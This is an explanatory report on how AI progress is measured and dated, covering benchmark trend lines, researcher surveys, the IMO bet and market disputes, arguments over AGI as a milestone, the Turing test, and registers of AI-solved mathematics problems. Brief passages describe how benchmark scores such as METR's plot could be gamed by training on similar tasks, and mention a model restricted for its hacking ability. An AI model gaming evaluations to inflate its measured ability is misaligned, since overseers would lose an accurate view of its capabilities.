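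Shorter jumps are easier to find on narrower measures. For example, Mythos Preview had a seven-month lead in cybersecurity when Epoch AI measured it in June 2026. That lead was in exploiting software flaws, and the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a similar leap in the model's general abilities, based on Anthropic's own index. It also suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large model, in which case progress could slow again, and that the company's internal scores may make the model look better than it is.

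Fable 5's score on the public ECI gives a rough idea of how large Mythos Preview's general jump could have been. If Mythos Preview had scored as high, it would have been about 2.5 months ahead of the trend line when it was announced in April. That probably overstates its lead, since Fable 5 was a newer model. Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability looks real, but there is little sign of an equal jump in its other abilities.

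### What the tests leave out

The three measures on which progress sped up in Epoch AI's study draw heavily on programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in both fields, which makes them easy to test and to train on, so developers have improved their models most in the areas that researchers can measure best.

Time horizons can be very different in other areas. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

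METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also states that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months, and four is closer to the recent rate.

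Tests on real work support the same conclusion. Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong objection to reading the horizon as the length of job a company can hand over, but a weaker one to METR's own measurements, because Naam tested extrapolations from another index and METR warns that real jobs are messier than its tasks.

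A score can also depend heavily on a few tasks. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's score, even by accident, by training on similar problems.

People who compile benchmarks make choices much like those of timeline editors. In its July 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI reported adding 13 benchmarks to its collection, seven of which count towards the ECI. It also introduced EBR-bench, in which models play the same complex board game repeatedly, and found little evidence that they learned from experience. Each new test can change both the scores and the slope of the curve, while abilities that nobody has tested have no effect on it.

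## Milestones named in advance by surveys, bets and forecasting questions

Benchmark charts contain only scores, but many people follow AI through events, such as the first time a program proves a great theorem or passes for a human. Surveys, bets and forecasting questions name such events in advance.

Naming milestones in advance avoids the kind of hindsight that led Globaïa to include a 2014 paper on attention in its timeline. It also keeps failures visible, because a forecaster who sets a deadline has to admit missing it, whereas Thompson could leave an expired projection in his timeline.

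People can't name a milestone they haven't imagined. The first survey below, from 2016, covered 32 separate tasks, but none required one program to do many of the others, as chatbots now can. It is also difficult to decide later whether an event has happened, because somebody has to compare the facts with wording written years before. Forecasters call this wording the resolution criteria.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

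Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led three surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third and compared it with the first two.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they asked | 2015 authors at two conferences | Half of the 2021 authors at the same two | 2022 authors at six venues |
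| Respondents | 352 (21% of those asked) | About 700 | 2,778 (15%) |
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Half the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was to be reached within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years would pass before the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

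These dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents who estimated probabilities gave machines an even chance of doing every task in 34 years, while those who estimated years gave an even chance in 17. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Asking about jobs instead of tasks made the date about 70 years later, although machines that can do every task could presumably do every job.

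The answers also conflict in a smaller way. The 2023 median for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 2050, three years later than the median for doing every task better than people. Mathematicians do sometimes solve such problems, so the wider milestone shouldn't come first. (About 250 people answered the mathematics question and 1,714 the general one, which may explain part of the difference.)

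### Five tasks and what became of them

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". They told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so. A task can therefore become feasible up to a year before anyone does it, or without anyone ever doing it.

| Task | Median, 2016 survey | Median, 2023 survey | Position in late 2026 |
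|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | By 2033 | Met, probably by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they had | 2034 | By 2033 | No well-known example |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | By 2033 | Met, almost certainly |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 | Disputed |
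| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 | Met in September 2026, on the likeliest reading |

"By 2033" means only that the task isn't among the six for which Grace and colleagues list a 2023 median more than ten years away. (Elsewhere they write that there were four such tasks, not six.)

The essay had to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Plagiarism detectors look for copied text, and a chatbot writes new sentences, so the second condition was easy to meet once ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Schools have since adopted software that tries to recognise AI writing. A reader who counts that software as a plagiarism detector could still dispute the verdict, but hardly anyone in 2016 would have used the term that way.

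AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol less than two months before the 2016 survey opened, so the survey's Go task required a program to win after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo a hundred million against itself. Few laboratories have had a reason to attempt the limited version since. Respondents had to judge feasibility regardless of what laboratories would choose to do, so the lack of an example doesn't show that the task is infeasible, and only an attempt could settle whether it is.

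The Putnam has known solutions, marks and a ranking of human entrants, so the wording of a milestone based on it leaves little room for argument. A laboratory whose model can settle problems that professionals had failed to solve for decades could almost certainly build one that matches the best undergraduates on it.

The milestone for mathematical research is harder to judge. The system must prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and the full description ends with "including generating the theorems to prove". AI systems produced hundreds of new results in 2026, but the most famous ones answered questions that people had posed. People who put more weight on the proofs will say that AI has met the milestone nearly twenty years early, but others can reasonably disagree because the system must also come up with the theorems.

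The open-problem task gives a system a list of famous problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The system has to "solve one without more input from humans". OpenAI did something very similar when it set an unreleased model to work on all six Millennium problems then open. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, with a version that a computer can check. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort used up to 10,000 agents and took about 88 hours.

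It is less clear whether people gave further input, because OpenAI's account of the run doesn't establish how much staff steered the agents. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI, while the summary beneath it credits mathematicians at OpenAI. Willison (2026) describes a further dispute in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, partly in OpenAI's own coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their drafts. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work, but that it couldn't rule out a contribution from de-identified data. Even if the drafts did help in training, that help came before the task began, and on a literal reading only help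 given after that point counts as "more input".

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a bigger result but a worse fit, because it involved a great deal of human input. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge said he guided the search himself and credited Anthropic's Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

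OpenAI's agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September 2026, but a milestone is "feasible" once a well-resourced laboratory could do the job in under a year. If the proof counts, the milestone therefore dates from early September 2025, less than two years after the 2023 survey and 25 years before its median.

A median of 2050 allows for earlier dates, so one early result doesn't prove that the respondents were badly calibrated. These five tasks were also chosen because their wording makes them useful examples, so they aren't a fair sample of the survey. But other forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence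 Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions and can earn up to 42 points. About 8% win gold.

A group of researchers turned the contest into a test for AI. Their *IMO Grand Challenge* proposed these rules:

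- The AI writes each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and the check takes no more than ten minutes.
- It has the same time as a human contestant but may use any amount of computing power.
- It gets no partial credit.
- Its developers release it as open source before the first day of the contest, in a form that others can easily run.
- It can't use the internet.

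In November 2021, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, were looking for a disagreement that future events could settle, and they chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

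They staked reputation rather than money. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it twice the probability the other did earns one "bit" of credit, because log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men thought that outcome likely. Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to perhaps 50%.

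Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported a score of 28 points, one short of gold. A year later, two companies reached that year's gold threshold of 35 points. OpenAI announced its result just after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind (2025) followed on 21 July.

| Condition | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
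|---|---|---|---|
| Enough points for gold | No, 28 | Yes, 35 | Yes, 35 |
| Same time limit as contestants | No, up to three days | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs a computer can check | Yes, mostly in Lean | No, ordinary prose | No, ordinary prose |
| Graders | Two eminent mathematicians | Three former medallists | The contest's own graders |
| Open source before the contest | No | No | No |

No system in the table meets every condition. The 2024 system produced the kind of proof that the Grand Challenge required but was too slow. The 2025 systems were fast enough but wrote their proofs in prose. If the 2024 system had scored one more point, people judging by points alone would have dated the milestone a year earlier.

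Small margins like these are a weakness of medals as a measure. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* calls them a "fickle metric" for AI, because the threshold depends only on how people score, and people and machines find different problems hard. An AI could win gold without being any better than the year before if the problems that suit machines happened to defeat most students.

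Christiano had tried to avoid this with a second forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was about algebra and problem 3 was about combinatorics (counting and arranging things), in which case he counted problem 3. This exception applied in 2024, when Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6, an algebra problem that only five contestants solved, but failed problem 3, which was about combinatorics. In 2025 neither company's model solved problem 6. Christiano was therefore wrong about gold but right about the hardest problem, though in 2024 only because of the exception, which he had written more than two years earlier.

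### One result, opposite answers

After July 2025, nearly the same question got different answers on different markets. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged success. Christiano did, and it resolved "yes". On Polymarket, where users bet real money, "no" sold for 99.9 cents on the dollar in late trading on *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*.

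Polymarket's rule required an AI to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, but its named sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a separate competition to produce an AI of gold-medal standard. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* likewise relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. A trader who read only the title of either market would have expected July's results to settle it.

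The Grand Challenge's verdict was a poor basis for resolving a market because the challenge had no agreed rules. In a discussion on 21 July (Lean community, 2025), one member doubted that anyone was claiming to have met its presumed conditions, and another pointed out that nobody had ever made the rules official.

Yudkowsky foresaw part of the problem in 2021, when he called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by his 16% only for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano's version referred to the "time controls etc." of the Grand Challenge, and a bettor determined not to lose could have argued that "etc." covered open source. The two men settled the bet without a dispute because both cared about the capability.

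They had been less careful about the deadline. In a later comment on the market, Christiano explained that they had used both "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO" in the original exchange, and that he had meant an AI built before the contest. If an AI had achieved a strong result in October 2025, when the problems were already widely published, the bet could have resolved differently under the two wordings.

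Each disputed condition serves a different purpose. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports a complaint that the three medallists who graded OpenAI's proofs had not followed the official marking guidelines. Proofs in Lean would have prevented that complaint, and Google DeepMind avoided it by having its proofs officially graded. An open model lets outsiders repeat the result. The time limit makes the contest look fair, but less so when the machine can use unlimited computing power.

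Availability is the most important condition for anyone asking what the public could use. The creator of another Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, judged from an independent evaluation that no such model came close. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, called its own gold-medal system experimental, so July 2025 belongs on a timeline of capabilities rather than products.

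A forecasting question can state a condition in its title. One example is *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) on Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts. In March 2025 the median forecast was 2026. The word "open-source" in the title excludes OpenAI's private model.

### A question about general AI

Conditions multiply when the milestone is a general ability. Another Metaculus question asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. One system has to do all four of these:

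- pass a typed conversation test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell programs from people
- answer questions that turn on what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore its 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

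The limit on SAT papers in the training data is now the most outdated condition. It was a sensible guard against memorising when developers trained programs on small, chosen datasets. Developers now train language models on much of the public web, which contains far more than ten SAT papers, so a model could settle a Millennium problem and still fail this condition. Developers also rarely publish the full contents of their training data, so a model could meet the condition without anyone being able to check.

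Forecasters have also argued about the conversation test. A judge could identify most chatbots by asking for something their developers forbid, such as instructions for a crime. A refusal would show that the program follows a company's policy, which has little to do with general intelligence.

Metaculus has a stronger version of the question, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. It replaces the Loebner-style test with a two-hour conversation in which judges deliberately ask difficult questions, and it adds robotics. One success is enough, provided the test is "well-designed to the estimation of Metaculus Admins". This condition guards against a weak test, but it requires forecasters to predict the administrators' judgment as well as the progress of AI.

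Strictly, a forecast on either question covers only those particular results. Someone who quotes the median as the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, assumes that AGI will arrive when the criteria are met.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, reject that assumption. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could dispute that the bomb had exploded and because it quickly affected the war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

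They argue that nobody will be able to observe AGI's arrival, and cite the reception of OpenAI's o3 as evidence. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, and others saw a marginal improvement. They also argue that better definitions don't help, because each kind has a fault. A definition based on economic impact describes the world more than the system, so nobody can apply it on the day of release. A definition based on humanlike understanding depends on internal properties that are hard to observe, and one based on test scores encourages developers to aim at the tests.

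They also point out that electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, because firms adopting them had to reorganise, train staff and develop new products. If AI follows the same path, businesses and governments have no reason to act on the day a company announces that it has built AGI.

One contract did make such an announcement matter. According to natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. Until then, the clause was a counterexample to the claim that AGI has no practical consequences. Its removal supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the other point, since two companies with a great deal at stake preferred a date to a threshold they might have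 had to argue about.

Even if most of this criticism is right, a threshold can be useful without marking a sudden change in the world. It can work as a tripwire, a specific event that people choose beforehand together with what they will conclude or do if it happens. Christiano did this in his forecast when he wrote down how far his probabilities would move. Without such a commitment, people can explain away each new result.

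The argument from adoption is also weaker for misuse than for economic growth. One group with a hacking tool can do serious harm long before most firms have reorganised around AI. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what it could do in tests, and waiting to measure its effect on society would have defeated the purpose of the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning systems for AI that improves itself without limit, and these warning systems need some threshold for issuing a warning.

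This reply works for narrow thresholds that outsiders can check, but not for "AGI", and even a clear event is a poor warning sign if nobody has agreed what it would mean. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams traces its symbolic importance to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an imagined AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. That story is about a machine pursuing a goal destructively, so it doesn't show what to conclude from a proof that a mathematician and a chatbot find together. Williams thinks the skill involved might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and no criterion written beforehand settles the question.

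### The Turing test and moving goalposts

People often accuse AI's critics of moving the goalposts by naming a harder test after a machine passes the one they named first. Sometimes the critics have changed their standard. In other cases the test turned out to be a poor proxy, because a machine could pass it without having the quality it was supposed to indicate. A pass is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

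Some milestones come from the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. He predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the test in nearly this form. Each judge spent five minutes talking to a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the person.

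| Program | How often judges took it for the human | How often judges were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of person | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-4.5, without that instruction | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot | 23% | 77% |

GPT-4.5 passes by Turing's number with or without the instruction, and ELIZA falls seven percentage points short. The event he described happened about 25 years later than he expected. A critic who had promised to accept this result as proof of thinking but now insists on a longer conversation has changed the standard.

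The table is also good evidence that the test is a poor proxy for understanding. Both GPT-4.5 rows come from the same model, and telling it to play a character doubled its success rate but can't have doubled its understanding. Nearly a quarter of judges also mistook a 1960s program, which works by matching patterns in the user's words, for the real person. The score partly measures style and what judges expect a machine to sound like.

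A critic can accept that the machine passed, regret having trusted the test, and ask for a better one without being evasive. The critic's case is stronger if the better test was proposed before the result. Metaculus had specified a two-hour test with hostile judges in a question years before Jones and Bergen published, so a forecaster who was waiting for that test in 2025 hadn't changed the standard in response to their result.

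Changing a milestone's standard can also make it easier for machines to meet. Neither gold-winning model at the 2025 Olympiad was open, and in the Lean community's discussion of the event, one member suggested that the Grand Challenge's committee could loosen the open-source rule a little.

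## Lists of discoveries credited to AI

Forecasters write their criteria before an event, but people who keep lists of AI's discoveries have to decide after someone announces a result whether it was new, who found it and when. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI staff announced a set of results that weren't new.

The results concerned the Erdős problems, some of the thousands of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, marking each as solved, or as open if he didn't know of a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had settled some of these years earlier, and their status changed only because someone had found or checked the old proof.

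The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT, which pointed him to an existing solution. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from a university to work for OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11. GPT-5 had found the solutions in other people's papers, but OpenAI staff presented this as a breakthrough. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash and a since-deleted post by Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at the company, about the solutions.

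### A register with six categories

Terence Tao started a public wiki page that lists AI contributions to Erdős problems, and others help to maintain it. It separates literature searches from new proofs, full solutions from partial ones, and results that needed significant human help from those that didn't. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the problems in each category, using data up to 30 June 2026:

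| Category | Human involvement | Earlier literature | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Not significant | None found | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | Not significant | Found afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | Not significant | Known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant | Varies | 116 |
| Literature search | – | What the AI was looking for | 77 |
| Formalisation | – | A proof or result to put into formal language | 184 |

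A problem can appear in more than one row, for instance if one AI system solves it and another formalises the proof. A reader counting the Erdős problems AI has solved could get 57 from this table, 118 by adding the next two rows, or as many as 234 by including collaborations. The two larger figures count some problems more than once, and all three can include partial solutions.

Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through literature searches. By June 2026, the rows for proofs had far more entries than the row for searches. A register that merged these rows would show more activity but not the shift from searches to proofs.

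The maintainers warn that the number of problems solved isn't a score, because the problems vary enormously in difficulty. They also treat every "open" label as provisional. Nobody has to report a failed attempt, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the register.

### Looking for earlier solutions

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 on Bloom's site. He had produced it with his friend Liam Price and GPT-5.2, and believed 333 was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

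By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how it came to count as AI's own work. Some people on the site first thought a human observation had helped, but Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched that AI had produced the result autonomously. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched for one and found nothing. Nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists, so an entry like this one records only that a search found none.

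Some earlier solutions are in places few researchers would look. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397, another that GPT-5.2 Pro worked on, had appeared on the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The register shows how common this is. Its first two rows list 81 problems that AI solved with little human involvement and, at the time, no known earlier literature. Comparable literature later turned up for 24 of them, or 30%. That share can only grow as people keep searching, which would move more problems out of the first row. It doesn't apply to famous problems, because thousands of specialists would know if someone had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, whereas an obscure question about divisibility might have a forgotten answer.

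### Fixing the list of problems

Bloom's collection grew from nearly 1,000 problems in August 2025 to 1,217 when Quanta Magazine published its article about a year later. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a site that tracks the collection, shows that the number of resolved problems has risen by 224 since its first snapshot, and their share from 35.5% to 47.2%. Adding a problem also changes that share, lowering it if the problem is open and raising it if it has already been solved. According to the site, its dates are those of database updates, so a burst of entries could come from one busy week of editing.

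A compiler can avoid this by choosing the problems first and then waiting to see which are solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI staff and mathematicians fixed a list of 68 difficult Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of them. This count includes solutions found without AI, so a compiler can measure the pace of solutions without first dividing the credit between people and AI.

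djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, applied a rule to the whole of mathematics, ranking problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

A list built from successes can't support a comparison like this. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) ranks 50 open-problem claims from papers that used AI, 14 of them about Erdős problems. It omits problems on which AI failed, and it presents the ranking as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of solved problems. By contrast, the 100 problems in djbinder's list include ones that AI hasn't solved.

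The rule protects against hindsight only if the ranking doesn't depend on the results. When someone solves a problem, more papers mention it. A compiler who counted those papers would move solved problems up the list and then find that many problems near the top had been solved. The count must therefore include only papers that appeared before the first of the proofs.

Comparisons with earlier decades are also difficult because a list of problems still open in 2026 can't include any that people solved in the 1990s. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used solved and unsolved conjectures from Wikipedia to estimate that half of them get resolved within about 100 years. The researchers warned of biases, since people may remember a conjecture because it took so long to prove. At that rate, about one conjecture on a list of 100 open ones would be resolved in the first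 17 months. That agrees fairly well with djbinder's earlier period, in which at most 31 problems were solved in 34 years. At either rate, a typical six months would pass without a resolution.

### What mentions miss

Counting mentions measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which depends only partly on its importance. The Riemann hypothesis is mentioned often because other theorems assume it. A problem central to a small field gets few mentions, and mentions of a problem without a settled name are hard to count.

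Other compilers rank problems by judgment. Epoch AI's staff sorted open problems into tiers of significance for *About FrontierMath*, with help from mathematicians. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems in pairs, giving slightly more weight to models from OpenAI and Anthropic than to two Chinese families, GLM and DeepSeek. This method can find important problems that few papers mention, but it also leaves AI models to judge which AI successes matter.

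ProofAtlas's list of 500 problems, which is ranked in a completely different way, provides a rough check on djbinder's. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer analyzed OpenAI's October release and found apparent proofs of 90 (18%) of the ProofAtlas problems. This makes it unlikely that djbinder's total is high only because AI happened to suit the most-mentioned problems.

The count also depends on what "resolved" means. In its edition of 6 October 2026, ProofAtlas marks 243 of its 500 problems as open with some special cases solved, so a compiler who accepted special cases could count nearly half the list as progress. Even a result on a Millennium problem needs qualification. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) specifies that the Navier–Stokes result concerns fluids with a smooth outside force acting on them. The Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the problem allows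 such a force, but the question remains open for fluids without one.

djbinder's post lists problems solved "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance". It dates the solution of the Riemann hypothesis to 20 November and credits Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal Claude models. Because one row can cover work by both a person and AI models, the total doesn't show how much either contributed.

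The central finding would hold under much stricter rules. Even if 28 of the 32 problems were excluded as partial, disputed or mostly human work, the six-month total would still match the earlier full-year record of four. The finding also doesn't depend on AI being especially good at counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

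### One release, several success rates

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. These contain solutions or partial results for 372 problems, so the size of the release depends on whether one counts papers or problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

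Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. These shares give several success rates:

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solution or special cases | about 335 | 90% | 8.4% |
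| Full solution | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |

Both figures are correct, but 63% describes what OpenAI chose to publish, while 5.9% is closer to the chance that the model would fully solve a problem OpenAI gave it. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement put the success rate at 45%. A fall from 45% to 9% would be alarming if the problems had been equally hard, but the success rate can fall even as a model improves if the developer moves on to harder problems.

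The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's two studies of Erdős problems. In January 2026, one of its teams tested a system on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. The system solved four (0.6%) and found forgotten solutions to nine more, which would raise the rate to 1.9% if they count. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports nine solutions from 353 problems, or 2.5%. That study used only problems already written in formal language, and this selection may explain part of the difference. The second study's system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

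Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated cost of each result. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model failed on about ten problems for every one on which it got a result. If the failures took as long, each result cost closer to $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a problem that professionals had failed to solve.

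At least one of the most famous results, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by OpenAI's model, doesn't belong in this calculation. OpenAI said that the proof didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more computing. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all have a real part of ½, and the model proved the weaker statement that none of them has a real part above ⅞. Whether the result counts as "fully solved" depends on which problem is named, because the proof settles the quasi-Riemann hypothesis completely but was only a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved six weeks later. A register could reasonably list the two proofs in one row or two.

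### Withdrawals and dates

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 others.

Three out of 722 is a low rate, but the manuscripts aren't independent. One settles the decades-old question of whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof uses new results from two other manuscripts in the release, so an error in either could invalidate it too. Computer-checked proofs reduce this risk, and Leech and colleagues found a complete one in Lean for 42%. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), put the share at about 60% by counting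 groups of results with some formalisation.

All this work has the same posting date, so a monthly chart based on that date would show 372 results in October and none in September. But OpenAI's folder names show that the model did the work over more than one day. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is in a folder dated 18 September, and the quasi-Riemann proof is in one dated 30 September.

Those dates don't show when the model found each proof, either. The manuscript on equations and fractions has a folder dated 6 October, but one of the two results it depends on is in a folder dated 7 October, the day after the release. The folder dates therefore probably record when OpenAI finished or last revised a manuscript. This makes no difference to a six-month count like djbinder's, since every date falls inside the period, but the dates aren't a reliable way to measure whether the model worked faster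 in late September than in early October.

### Dividing the credit

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The paper's only listed author was "OpenAI". Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper that assessed the proof and gave a shorter version, and others substantially improved the result within weeks. A list can correctly credit the disproof to the model, but it would need to name people if it included the best known result.

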